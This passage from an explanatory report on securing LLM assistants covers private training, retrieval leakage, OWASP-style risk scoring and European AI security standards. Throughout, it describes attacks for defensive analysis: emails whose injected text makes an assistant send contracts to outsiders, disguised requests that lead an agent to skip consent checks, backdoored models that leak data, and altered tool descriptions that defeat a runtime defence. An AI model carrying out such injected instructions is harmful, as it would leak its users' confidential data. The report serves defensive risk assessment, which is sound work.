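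Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely one item can make any result. The limit is a factor of e^ε, which is about 7.4 at ε = 2, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance on top of that factor. The protected item can be a passage, a document or everything a person wrote, depending on the unit chosen.

VaultGemma has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and its protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a ten-digit phone number appears in one training sequence, a model trained without the number might have a 1 in 10 billion chance of producing it by luck. For VaultGemma, the chance is at most e² + 1.1 ≈ 8.5 in 10 billion.

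An attacker cannot weaken this guarantee by wording a prompt cleverly. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that no later computation on the result can reduce the protection unless it uses the private data again. Each further use of that data adds to the privacy loss, so the developer has to track the total.

### Clipping and noise

The usual training method repeats four steps:

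1. Pick a random batch of training sequences.
2. For each sequence separately, calculate a gradient, which is a list of the changes to the weights that would make the model predict that sequence better.
3. Clip the gradients by shrinking any that are longer than a set limit. If the limit is 1, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to a tenth of its size.
4. Add the clipped gradients together, add random noise to every number in the total, divide by the batch size and update the weights.

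Clipping limits how much one unusual sequence can change the model's weights, and the noise masks the change that remains. The model can still learn grammar because thousands of sequences shift the weights in the same direction, and their combined effect is larger than the noise.

Noor and colleagues also tested clipping without noise. At ten repetitions, it reduced Llama's leakage from 64% to almost nothing, but at fifty, Llama returned every address and number. Gemma 3 leaked more at fifty repetitions with clipping (83%) than without it (62%). When they added noise (ε = 5), none of 9,600 attempts across the four models succeeded.

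The method takes a lot of computing power. Google used batches of about 518,000 sequences and 100,000 updates, equivalent to going through the 13-trillion-token dataset about four times. Large batches keep the noise small relative to what the model is learning. Google's researchers had first worked out how computing power, privacy and performance trade off in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025). They mainly recommend training a much smaller model with much larger batches than usual.

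### What VaultGemma lost

Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), describes a memorisation test on about a million training samples. The researchers gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact copies and no near copies (differing by up to 10%). Every non-private Gemma model they compared it with had memorised some text.

The same report compares VaultGemma's abilities with those of two non-private models. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

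| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) compare the model's usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe than VaultGemma, so privacy may not account for the whole difference between them. The large loss in general knowledge is still to be expected, because the training method treats an obscure fact and a secret the same way if each appears in a single sequence.

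VaultGemma also makes more false statements than Gemma 3 1B. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check their claims. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training ended before anyone had written the reference articles. In models the researchers fine-tuned with differential privacy, probability was spread over more possible next words, which can include wrong ones. A company that reduces leakage this way may therefore increase misinformation, another risk on OWASP's list.

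Google expected further research to narrow the gap with ordinary models, but there is little sign of that yet. Ramesh and colleagues in September 2026 and Noor and colleagues in November still used VaultGemma as their privately pretrained model, and neither study includes a stronger successor. Wang and colleagues reduced the computation needed to set up private training by tuning it on a small model first, but the language model they tested was GPT-2. Ordinary models have improved a great deal in the meantime, so the gap has probably widened.

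Some of the work has moved to private fine-tuning. Sinha's talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026) is about using it to adapt models to company data. Private fine-tuning can also reduce accuracy. Noor and colleagues tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another, a task on which guessing would score about 33%. Private fine-tuning reduced Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 87% to 74% and Llama's from 79% to 47%.

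### One secret in many sequences

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or nearly 800 words. If a secret appears in k sequences, the guarantee for the secret has an epsilon of k × ε and a larger delta.

| Sequences containing the phone number | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 in 10 billion |
| 7 | About 1 in 7,000 |
| 12 | No limit |

Google sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate unit, so a secret in a single document can appear in seven sequences. A customer's number that appears in fifty letters would have no formal protection.

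These limits describe the worst case, and actual leakage can be lower. Noor and colleagues' privately trained models leaked nothing even at fifty repetitions, far beyond the point where the formal limit is meaningful. But their attacks were simple, and Sinha and McKenna say that VaultGemma can generally provide a fact that many sequences contain. The training method must allow this for the model to learn common facts, such as the capital of France, but it treats a widely copied secret the same way.

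Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting each user's data as one unit when it is clear which data belongs to which user. The example company could treat all its letters to and from one customer as one unit. That would protect the repeated phone number, but not a customer who also appears in other people's letters.

Private pretraining doesn't protect data added later. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma by the ordinary method, it returned 46% of the addresses and numbers they had repeated fifty times in the fine-tuning data.

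*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) objects that this kind of training protects against an attacker who has the weights, while users of a hosted model see only its answers. Developers of hosted models may therefore be using more protection than they need. The objection does not apply to VaultGemma, whose weights anyone can download, and it is weaker for any model whose weights might be stolen.

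### Leaks while the assistant is running

Private training does not protect text that a model receives after training. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 privately and then gave it 1,500 new prompts. They could match the model's internal numbers for each prompt to the right prompt, however strict the privacy setting.

The measures for a running system depend on where the leaked text comes from:

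| What leaks | Main measures | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Removing duplicates and personal details, private training | A secret appears in many sequences |
| Retrieved documents | Access checks before retrieval, data minimisation | The file's own permissions are wrong |
| Private data in an agent's messages or shared files | Checks on every outgoing action | The check misses a disguised disclosure |
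| User messages and logs | Redaction, retention limits | Redaction misses a detail |
| Hidden instructions | Keeping secrets out of the prompt | Users learn the company's rules |

**Retrieved documents.** When a new employee asks the example company's assistant what the largest supplier charges, the retrieval software should identify the employee and exclude every document that person is not allowed to open before searching the rest. The model cannot quote a contract that never entered its context window. If the software instead retrieves everything and tells the model what to keep confidential, the protection depends on the model following that instruction.

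The search therefore has to run with the employee's current permissions, not those of an account that can read every file. If the permissions are out of date, someone who left a project this morning could still get its files this afternoon. An access check would not protect a salary file left open to all staff, because everyone has permission to read it.

Adding noise to the search instead has worked badly. *ScoreShield* (2026) applies differential privacy to the scores that decide which documents to retrieve. Gemma 3 12B answered 55% of questions correctly when retrieval had no noise, against a baseline of about 46%. At ε = 1, accuracy fell to 39%. It recovered only at ε = 100, where the privacy guarantee is meaningless because e^ε is a 44-digit number.

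**Data minimisation** means giving the model only what the task needs. If an employee asks when a contract expires, software can give the model the expiry clause and leave out the prices. This limits the damage from mistakes and injected instructions, but the software may leave out something the answer depends on.

An agent with legitimate access to a document may still disclose it to the wrong person. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested an agent prompted to check for consent before sharing private data. Older attacks obtained 1.9% to 3.0% of the protected items. New attacks that disguised the request, for example as help with a shared document, obtained 44% to 76%. The agent skipped the consent check because it did not identify the disguised messages as requests for information.

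FlowSeal, the proposed alternative, labels records by owner and checks every attempt to write or share something, whether or not the agent detects a privacy issue. It limited leaks to between 0% and 3.3% in all the tests, and the agent completed 72% of ordinary tasks, compared with 76% under the best of the other defences. FlowSeal still uses a language model to compare the outgoing text with the protected records, and the tests did not cover prompt injection.

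A log that records the whole context window contains the user's messages and a copy of every document the assistant retrieved. Someone without access to the contract folder might then be able to read the contracts in the log. The company needs logs to detect attacks, but it can usually record which tools the assistant called without keeping all the text. It can also redact phone numbers and passwords before storage, and delete full conversations after, say, 30 days. A break-in would then expose about a twelfth as much text as if the company kept conversations for a year.

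The model's provider may also keep what employees type and train later models on it. Timeplus, a software company, lists an opt-out from such training among the main measures in OWASP's 2025 guidance on disclosure. The provider may still keep the messages after an opt-out.

OWASP's entry on hidden context exposure was called "system prompt leakage" in the 2025 edition. Akamai, a security company, counts the entry's wider scope among the most notable changes in 2026. Developers should write the system prompt and any other hidden text assuming that a user will eventually read it.

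Users may therefore obtain a password that is in a prompt, and the password can also end up in every log that records the prompt. It belongs in separate software, as Deep and colleagues recommend, and that software should check the user's permissions before using it. Rules with consequences also belong in separate software. If the payment software enforces a rule that refunds above €500 need a manager's approval, it does little harm for a customer to read that rule in the prompt. If a developer has already put a password in a prompt, the company has to change the password, because copies may remain in the logs even after someone deletes it from the prompt.

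## Choosing measures for one deployment: a worked risk assessment

To choose among the measures against injection, poisoning, theft and leakage, the example company has to work out how much each threat matters to its own assistant. *Mapping LLM Security Landscapes* (Pankajakshan, Biswal and colleagues, 2024) proposed doing this with an older risk-rating method that OWASP wrote for ordinary applications.

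### How the method scores a risk

OWASP treats risk as likelihood times impact. The assessor describes one attack, assumes the worst plausible attacker, and gives each listed factor a score from 0 to 9 by choosing the description that fits best.

Eight factors make up the likelihood. Four concern the attackers: their skill, their motive, the opportunity (how little access or money they need) and the size of the group. For size, a group of developers scores 2 and anonymous internet users score 9. The other four concern the weakness: how easy it is to discover, how easy it is to exploit, how widely known it is, and how likely an attack is to go unnoticed.

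Impact has four technical factors and four business factors. The technical factors are loss of confidentiality, integrity, availability and accountability (whether anyone can trace the attack to a person). The business factors are financial damage, reputation damage, non-compliance and privacy violation.

The assessor averages each set of scores. An average below 3 is low, from 3 to just under 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high. A table then gives the severity:

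| | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| High impact | Medium | High | Critical |
| Medium impact | Low | Medium | High |
| Low impact | Note | Low | Medium |

OWASP tells assessors to use the business impact when they have good information about it, and the technical impact otherwise. In its example, a weakness with medium likelihood has a technical impact of 7.25 but a business impact of 2.25, so its severity drops from High to Low.

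### The 2024 assessment

Pankajakshan and colleagues first sorted the ten risks on OWASP's 2023 list by the people they concern.

| Group | Risks that concern it | Risks left out |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that fine-tune an open model | 9 | Overreliance on the model's answers |
| Teams that build on another company's interface | 7 | Training data poisoning, model theft, overreliance |
| End users | 7 | Insecure plugins, supply chain, model theft |

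The ratings for each group are blank because likelihood and impact depend on the deployment. The sorting is a useful checklist, but it understates the risk to teams that rent a model. A backdoor in the provider's training data would still harm such a team's product, even though the team cannot prevent it.

The risk assessment scored only one system, an imaginary university's assistant fine-tuned on course and administrative records. Prompt injection scored 6.75 for likelihood and 4.5 for impact, so its overall risk was High. Training data poisoning scored 4.25 for likelihood and 5.5 for impact, so its overall risk was Medium.

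Those impact figures are averages of the technical and business scores. The business scores alone were 6 for injection and 7 for poisoning. Under OWASP's rule, injection would therefore be Critical and poisoning High.

### Scores for the company's assistant

The company rents its model, and its assistant reads outside mail, searches internal documents and sends email. An assessor could describe the four threats like this:

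- **Injection:** an outsider's email makes the assistant send the company's contracts to that outsider.
- **Poisoning:** someone at a supplier slips a false price list into the company's files, and the assistant quotes it to a customer.
- **Theft:** a thief obtains the company's access key and uses it to distil the provider's model at the company's expense.
- **Leakage:** the assistant searches with an account that can open every file, and an employee who asks about pay sees colleagues' salaries.

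The scores below are illustrative. A 0 means that the factor does not apply, as in the university example.

| Factor | Injection | Poisoning | Theft | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 6 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Motive | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Opportunity | 9 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Size of group | 9 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Ease of discovery | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Ease of exploit | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Awareness | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
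| Intrusion detection | 8 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| **Likelihood** | **7.1 (high)** | **4.9 (medium)** | **4.8 (medium)** | **5.0 (medium)** |
| Loss of confidentiality | 7 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Loss of integrity | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of availability | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Loss of accountability | 9 | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| **Technical impact** | **4.0 (medium)** | **2.5 (low)** | **3.5 (medium)** | **1.8 (low)** |
| Financial damage | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
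| Reputation damage | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Non-compliance | 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Privacy violation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Business impact** | **5.5 (medium)** | **2.0 (low)** | **1.5 (low)** | **3.5 (medium)** |
| **Severity** | **High** | **Low** | **Low** | **Medium** |

Injection has the highest likelihood because anyone on the internet can email the company and the technique is public knowledge. Theft scores low on intrusion detection because someone at the company checks the bill. The severity ratings use business impact. Using technical impact would make theft Medium and leakage Low, mainly because an anonymous thief is harder to trace than an employee, which is a poor reason to rank a stolen key above the salary file.

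The poisoning column covers only the company's own documents. The company knows too little about the provider's training data to score it.

### Avoid, reduce, transfer or accept

An organisation can treat a risk in four ways. It can avoid the risk by giving up the activity that causes it, for example by not letting the assistant read external email. It can reduce the likelihood or the impact, which is what most security measures do. It can transfer part of the cost to someone else, such as an insurer. Or it can accept the risk and do nothing more.

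Insurance transfers only part of the risk. If the contracts leak, an insurer may pay for lawyers and lost business, but the competitor still has the contracts, and the company still has to answer to the customers named in them.

Accepting a risk can be sensible. OWASP gives the example of spending $100,000 to stop fraud that costs $2,000 a year, which would take 50 years to pay for itself. But the company should set a spending limit on the access key wherever theft ranks, because the limit takes a few minutes to set and caps the cost of the theft scenario. OWASP's advice against fixing minor risks first, even when the fix is cheap, is too strict here. The company can accept the rest of the theft risk and most of the poisoning risk. For leakage, the obvious measure is to make the search use each employee's own permissions.

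### Comparing measures against injection

The rating method is good for finding the threat to treat first, but it is bad for comparing measures. If a measure made the injection almost impossible, ease of exploit would fall from 5 ("easy") to 1 ("theoretical"), but the likelihood would fall only from 7.1 to 6.6, which is still high. This happens because the method averages the scores, so a high score for the size of the attacker group can offset a low score for ease of exploit, even though an attack needs every step to work.

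Pankajakshan and colleagues also recommend leaving the impact scores unchanged when a system gets better defences, because an attacker who gets through can do as much damage as before. This is true of a filter but not of a limit on permissions, which reduces the damage a successful attacker can do.

Expected loss is a better basis for the comparison. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the company faces 10 serious injection attempts a year, that 1 in 10 would succeed, and that each success would cost €60,000. The expected loss is 10 × 0.1 × €60,000 = €60,000 a year. The assistant sends 30,000 messages a year to outsiders, and an hour of staff time costs €40.

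| Measure | Loss prevented | Yearly cost | Net saving | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on incoming mail | 20% (€12,000) | €5,000 | €7,000 | Some genuine mail |
| An employee approves each message to an outsider | 70% (€42,000) | €5,000 | €37,000 | 15 seconds per message |
| No internal documents in any request that involves outside mail | 80% (€48,000) | €15,000 | €33,000 | Answers that need both |
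| No sending to outsiders | 90% (€54,000) | €20,000 | €34,000 | A minute per message, because employees send their own replies |

On these figures, the company should choose approval. The result depends heavily on the 70%, which may be optimistic. With one successful injection a year, about one in 30,000 messages employees see would be malicious, and people who approve thousands of harmless messages tend to stop reading them. Approval would probably work better if the assistant asked for it only when a message goes to a new address or contains text from an internal document.

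After approval, the expected loss is €18,000 a year, but the company would actually lose €60,000 in contracts about once every three years. A company that could not survive one such loss should pay for a stricter measure, even if the average yearly loss does not justify the expense.

The manager who would bear the consequences, such as the head of purchasing, should decide whether to accept this residual risk, because a security engineer can estimate the chance of a theft but cannot decide how much the contracts are worth. The company should record the decision, its date and the changes that would reopen it, such as a new tool for the assistant. An employee who approves a single message has not accepted the risk for the company.

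### Two changes to the assistant

If the company removes the assistant's power to send mail, an injection can still produce a false summary, but it can no longer email the contracts to anyone. The company must also close the image route that EchoLeak used. If the company hosts its own model instead, and fine-tunes it on past correspondence, it takes over some of the provider's risks. The illustrative scores then change as follows, with likelihood and business impact in brackets:

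| Threat | Original assistant | No sending | Own fine-tuned model, with sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | High (7.1, 5.5) | Medium (7.1, 1.5) | High (7.1, 5.5) |
| Poisoning | Low (4.9, 2.0) | Low (4.9, 2.0) | Medium (5.1, 5.5) |
| Theft | Low (4.8, 1.5) | Low (4.8, 1.5) | Medium (5.5, 5.0) |
| Leakage | Medium (5.0, 3.5) | Medium (5.0, 3.5) | Medium (5.0, 4.0) |

Without sending, the approval step is unnecessary. Keeping internal documents away from outside mail is also no longer worth €15,000, because the whole remaining loss from injection is €6,000 a year. The company would do better to spend the money on file permissions.

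If the company hosts and fine-tunes its own model, it moves into the fine-tuning group in the 2024 sorting, which adds the risks of training data poisoning and model theft. A downloaded model may contain a backdoor that makes it email contracts to an attacker, so poisoning can now do as much damage as injection. The fine-tuned weights may also contain fragments of customers' letters, which makes the weights worth stealing. The company becomes responsible for checking hashes, using safe file formats, scanning for backdoors and limiting outgoing traffic. Theft would matter much less if the company hosted a public model without fine-tuning it, because anyone can download the same weights.

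### When success rates can be multiplied

The company might want two measures against injection. Approval misses 30% of attacks, and the rule about internal documents misses 20%. Multiplying the two gives 6%, but that is correct only if the measures fail independently. The general formula is:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

The two measures are independent if attacks that get past the first are no more likely than other attacks to get past the second. If the same attacks tend to get past both, up to 20% could get through.

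Suppose that 10 of every 100 attacks come from a supplier's hijacked account. The employee trusts the sender, and the software treats the supplier's mail as internal, so both measures fail every time. Of the other 90 attacks, approval misses 20 and the rule misses 10. Even if the measures fail independently on those 90, about 2 attacks get past both. In total, about 12 of 100 attacks succeed, twice the 6 we would expect from multiplying the measures' overall miss rates of 30% and 20%.

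With approval already in place, the rule would save another €14,400 a year if the failures were independent, but only about €10,700 once the hijacked accounts are counted. It costs €15,000, so it isn't worth adding in either case. In general, though, a company that wrongly assumes independence will tend to buy too many layers.

Measures are more likely to be independent when they rely on different information. A detector and an employee both judge the wording of a message, so one plausible message can fool both. A rule that checks only where a document came from does not depend on the wording.

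### What attack trees add

OWASP's method scores one threat at a time, but a real attack often combines several steps, and an attacker who finds one route blocked may try another. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, March 2026) represents both possibilities with attack-defence trees. The attacker's goal is at the root, and the branches are ways to reach it. The attacker needs only one of the options at an "or" branch, but all of them at an "and" branch. Defences are attached to the steps they make harder.

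The example is a hospital assistant. Each attack step gets an exploitability score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is also used for EchoLeak's severity scores. The score depends on how close the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, which privileges it needs and whether a user has to act. An "or" branch takes the score of its easiest option, and an "and" branch takes the score of its hardest step.

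To carry out a prompt injection, an attacker must first gain control of what reaches the model, for example by hijacking a user's computer, and then deliver the malicious text. Nagaraja and Bahsi compared four sets of defences against this attack path. They graded costs from 1 (a minor setting) to 4 (an organisation-wide programme).

| Defences | Getting access | Injecting text | Whole path | Overall score | Cost |
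|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | None |
| Protect users' computers | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protect all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean and mark the prompt text | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect all five ways in and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Protecting users' computers helps only a little because the attacker can use a stolen account instead. A list of separate threats would not have shown this.

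Human approval adds nothing to the score once all five ways in are protected, because the path is already as hard as its hardest step. Nagaraja and Bahsi call this a practical advantage, since it stops organisations from paying twice. But passing two hard steps is usually harder than passing one. If an attacker has an even chance at each of two independent steps, the chance of passing both is a quarter, while taking the lower of the two chances gives a half. Taking the lower chance is right only when everyone who passes the harder step also passes the easier one. It is a cautious assumption when nobody knows whether the layers are independent, but it undervalues an independent second layer.

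The example company should also draw its own tree. Better passwords would block the branch in which a thief logs in as an employee and copies the contracts without using the assistant, but they would not stop an injection that arrives by email.

### Limits on accumulated risk

Assessments like these happen before an attack. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI search company Perplexity, measures some risks while the agent is working. It builds on a 2004 proposal by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, to give each task a limited amount of risk and deny access when the task has used it up.

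Before a task starts, a language model extracts any limits in the user's request, such as a named recipient or a maximum payment, and assigns the task to a category. Each category has a list of permitted tools and separate thresholds for total tool calls, calls that change something or contact an outsider, and the amount of text processed. By default, each threshold is the level that 95% of harmless past tasks in the category stayed below.

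Ordinary code then checks every call and blocks any that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool that is not on the list. If a call would cross a threshold, the code pauses it and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises that threshold by half. This can stop attacks in which each step is allowed but the steps together do harm. In one of the paper's examples, injected text makes an agent restart a service repeatedly, so it is never available.

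Du and colleagues compared RATION with 13 other defences. The results for one set of tasks, in telecommunications, include measured versions of the three things the company had to guess:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 80.6% | 1.63 |
| Spotlighting | 31.7% | 78.0% | 1.63 |
| Progent | 30.5% | 77.2% | 4.29 |
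| Tool Filter (limits which tools are available) | 9.0% | 16.2% | 0.68 |
| RATION | 6.4% | 79.2% | 2.17 |

They also combine the columns into an "efficiency" score, which is the completion rate minus the attack rate, divided by the number of tokens. RATION scores highest, but the formula is a poor guide for choosing a defence. Using no defence scores higher (23.5) than using Progent (10.9), because the formula counts a stolen contract as no worse than an unfinished task and gives great weight to tokens, which are cheap.

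The study also has evidence on independence. On AgentDyn, adding the thresholds to RATION's other rules cut successful attacks from 5.9% to 1.4%. On the telecommunications tasks, the rate stayed at 6.4%. It would have fallen to about 1.5% if the thresholds had stopped the same share of the attacks that got past the other rules as they did on AgentDyn.

Attackers who could revise their attempts raised the success rate on those tasks to as much as 15.7%. The two automated attacks succeeded only by altering the descriptions of the agent's tools. RATION's design assumes these descriptions are trustworthy, so none of its layers guards against changes to them. When the researchers added an inexpensive check that restored the original descriptions before each run, the rate fell to 1.2%.

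The example company could set explicit limits on the first day, but it would need a record of past tasks to set the thresholds. The thresholds would also miss the theft the company fears most, because sending one contract in one email is not an unusual amount of activity. Only an explicit limit on recipients would catch that theft, and an employee who says "deal with today's mail" has not named any recipients.

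### False precision

The likelihood score of 7.1 is an average of eight opinions, not a measurement, and it does not mean a 71% chance. The difference between 4.8 for theft and 5.0 for leakage is not meaningful. OWASP says that a rating of low, medium or high is generally enough.

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) tested whether four scoring systems, including OWASP's, can distinguish between attacks on language models. Three models scored 56 published attacks, and the researchers checked the models' reasoning. Most of OWASP's factors varied by less than 10% of their average within each type of attack. Under CVSS, 55 of the 56 attacks received the same value for how the attacker reaches the system.

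This is a good argument against scoring attacks in the abstract, but a weaker one against scoring a deployment, because opportunity, detection and financial damage depend on who runs the system and what it can reach. Averaging three models' answers also hides some of the variation. Nagaraja and Bahsi had the same problem when 13 of their 15 main attack paths scored 7.5. They reply that the useful number is how much adding a defence lowers a score, and that the tree shows where two paths with equal scores differ.

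Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they scored common kinds of flaw inconsistently. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68% gave different severity ratings from the first time. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) reports little or no agreement between different scoring systems rating the same vulnerabilities.

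Clear instructions seem to help raters agree. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a study of a payment protocol for AI agents, eight people scored threats with a fixed guide after two practice examples. They matched the original rater's severity band in 111 of 120 cases. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.80, where 1 is perfect, but the margin of error was wide (0.52 to 0.98). Agreement also does not show that the band was right.

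For some purposes, raters may not need to agree exactly. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. Their ratings matched exactly for 60% of the controls and were within one level of each other for 96.7%. Disagreements often arose from controls that the documentation described but no software enforced. The company can learn more by asking why two raters differ on such a control than by averaging their scores.

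The university example contains similar errors. Its text describes awareness of the poisoning weakness as "hidden" (4 points), but the score sheet lists it as "unknown" (1 point). Correcting the score sheet raises the likelihood from 4.25 to about 4.6, which is still medium. The choice between using business impact and averaging both kinds of impact mattered far more, because it changed both severities.

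Nobody can tell the company how many serious injection attempts to expect, but it can calculate the number at which its decision would change. Ending outside sending prevents 20 percentage points more of the loss than approval does and costs €15,000 more, so it becomes the better choice when the expected loss exceeds €75,000. With the other figures fixed, that means more than 12.5 attempts a year, compared with the 10 assumed here. The detector ranks last at either number. The difference between the other two measures is too small to settle the choice, so the company should decide on other grounds, such as whether it could survive losing its contracts.

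OWASP's page opens with a notice that people have long argued about the skill factor. The method gives more points to more skilled attackers, so a leak that any employee can cause by accident scores 1 on this factor. One could as easily argue that an attack is more likely when it takes no skill. Reversing the scale raises the likelihood of leakage from 5.0 to 6.0 and its severity from Medium to High, while the other three threats keep their ratings. Raising any one of the four business factors for injection by a single option makes its severity Critical.

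The usual way to handle doubtful scores is to change them, repeat the assessment and see which decisions stay the same. Injection remains at least High if any single factor changes by one option, so it should still come first. Leakage may be Medium or High, but the company should correct its file permissions either way.

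## The European security standards for AI: EN 304 223 and prEN 18282

A company that assesses its own risks may disagree with its customers about which measures are enough. A security standard gives suppliers, buyers and auditors an agreed list of requirements. Europe has one for AI and is writing another. ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025, and any company can follow it now. prEN 18282, CEN and CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), is a draft from May 2026. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries.

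EN 304 223 covers AI systems in general. CEN and CENELEC are writing prEN 18282 mainly for systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment, credit assessment or critical infrastructure. If prEN 18282 passes the remaining steps, companies that follow it will have a legal advantage that EN 304 223 does not give them.

### Thirteen principles and 72 provisions

EN 304 223 arranges thirteen principles in five phases of a system's life.

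| Phase | Principles | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4 | Staff training, design, threat analysis, human responsibility |
| Secure development | 5–9 | Assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing |
| Secure deployment | 10 | Information and support for users |
| Secure maintenance | 11–12 | Updates, monitoring |
| Secure end of life | 13 | Disposal of data and models |

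Each principle contains numbered provisions, most of which name the party that has to act. ETSI lists developers, system operators, data custodians, end-users and "affected entities". It defines the last group as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems. It presumably means indirectly affected, because it also wants companies to support them after a security incident.

In the provisions, "shall" marks a requirement, which a company must meet to claim that it follows the standard, and "should" marks a recommendation. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only recommendations.

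For some tasks, the more useful half is only recommended. Operators must log what the system and its users do, but analysing the logs for signs of a breach is only recommended, so a company could meet every requirement with logs that nobody reads until something goes wrong. Operators must also adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI, but making sure they can restore a known good state is only a recommendation, as is using independent security testers.

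### How the provisions match the threats

Four provisions correspond closely to measures against the threats to the example company's assistant.

| Provision | What it asks for | Force | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-6 | Permissions on other systems only as the function requires, after a risk assessment | Shall | Injection, leakage |
| 5.2.2-2 | Controls against attacks through a developer's query interface, such as limits on the access rate | Shall, but rate limits are only an example | Theft, poisoning |
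| 5.2.4-1.2 | Published hashes for the model components a developer shares | Shall | Tampering after release |
| 5.2.4-2.1 | A record of each training source, such as the page's address, and the date and time of collection | Should | Poisoning |

The flexibility on rate limits is sensible, since looking for coordinated accounts, which is more promising against distillation, would also satisfy 5.2.2-2.

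The date in a source record can matter as much as the address. Suppose researchers discover that someone planted text on a web page on 3 March. A developer who collected the page in February knows its copy doesn't contain the planted text. Without the date, the developer would have to inspect the copy or throw it away. A related provision, 5.2.4-2, requires developers to document where public training data came from, but they could meet it with a much vaguer record.

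Provision 5.1.3-1 requires developers and operators to analyse threats, and recommends that the analysis cover attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. Model inversion means working out sensitive facts about the training data from the model's answers. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data.

None of the 72 provisions mentions prompt injection, which appears only in the introduction. The omission is strange because ETSI adopted the standard six months after the disclosure of EchoLeak, when OWASP already ranked injection as the top risk. Provision 5.1.2-2 still applies, since it requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks, which ETSI defines broadly enough to include injected text. The rule on permissions also limits what a successful injection can do. But a company that analysed only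 the three named attacks would miss the biggest risk to a mail assistant.

### prEN 18282: five threats and five kinds of measure

CEN and CENELEC wrote prEN 18282 to support Article 15(5) of the AI Act. That paragraph requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It lists five threats: data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes (model evasion), confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Where appropriate, providers need measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these threats. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

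For each of the five threats in this paragraph, the draft has a separate heading for each of the five kinds of measure, which makes 25 sets of measures. A provider has to establish the system's circumstances, weaknesses, threats and risks before choosing among them, and has to test and document the result afterwards. The testing chapter includes rules on when to repeat tests and on what testers should assume the attacker knows.

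CEN and CENELEC define both direct and indirect prompt injection, which ETSI does not. They say much less about preventing it. The clause on generative models, including language models, starts on page 35 of the draft and the next chapter starts on page 36, while the clause on data poisoning is about two pages long. The clause on generative models also lacks the five headings used for the other threats.

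A provider could look for help in the longer clause on model evasion. The draft defines evasion as altering a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs, which an email containing injected instructions does. Model theft through queries and the extraction of hidden instructions count as confidentiality attacks. The draft would probably not cover an assistant that quotes a salary file left open to all staff, because no third party attacked the system and ordinary file permissions belong to conventional security.

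The draft also lets a provider replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another measure, if it can justify the choice in its technical documentation. For example, a company that builds a recruitment tool on a rented model cannot scan the weights for backdoors. It could instead restrict the tool's permissions and explain why that keeps the risk acceptable. Without such an allowance, few companies that rent models could follow the standard. But it also lets a provider avoid an expensive measure by describing it as unattainable, so its value depends on how strictly someone checks the justification.

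### How a harmonised standard gains legal effect

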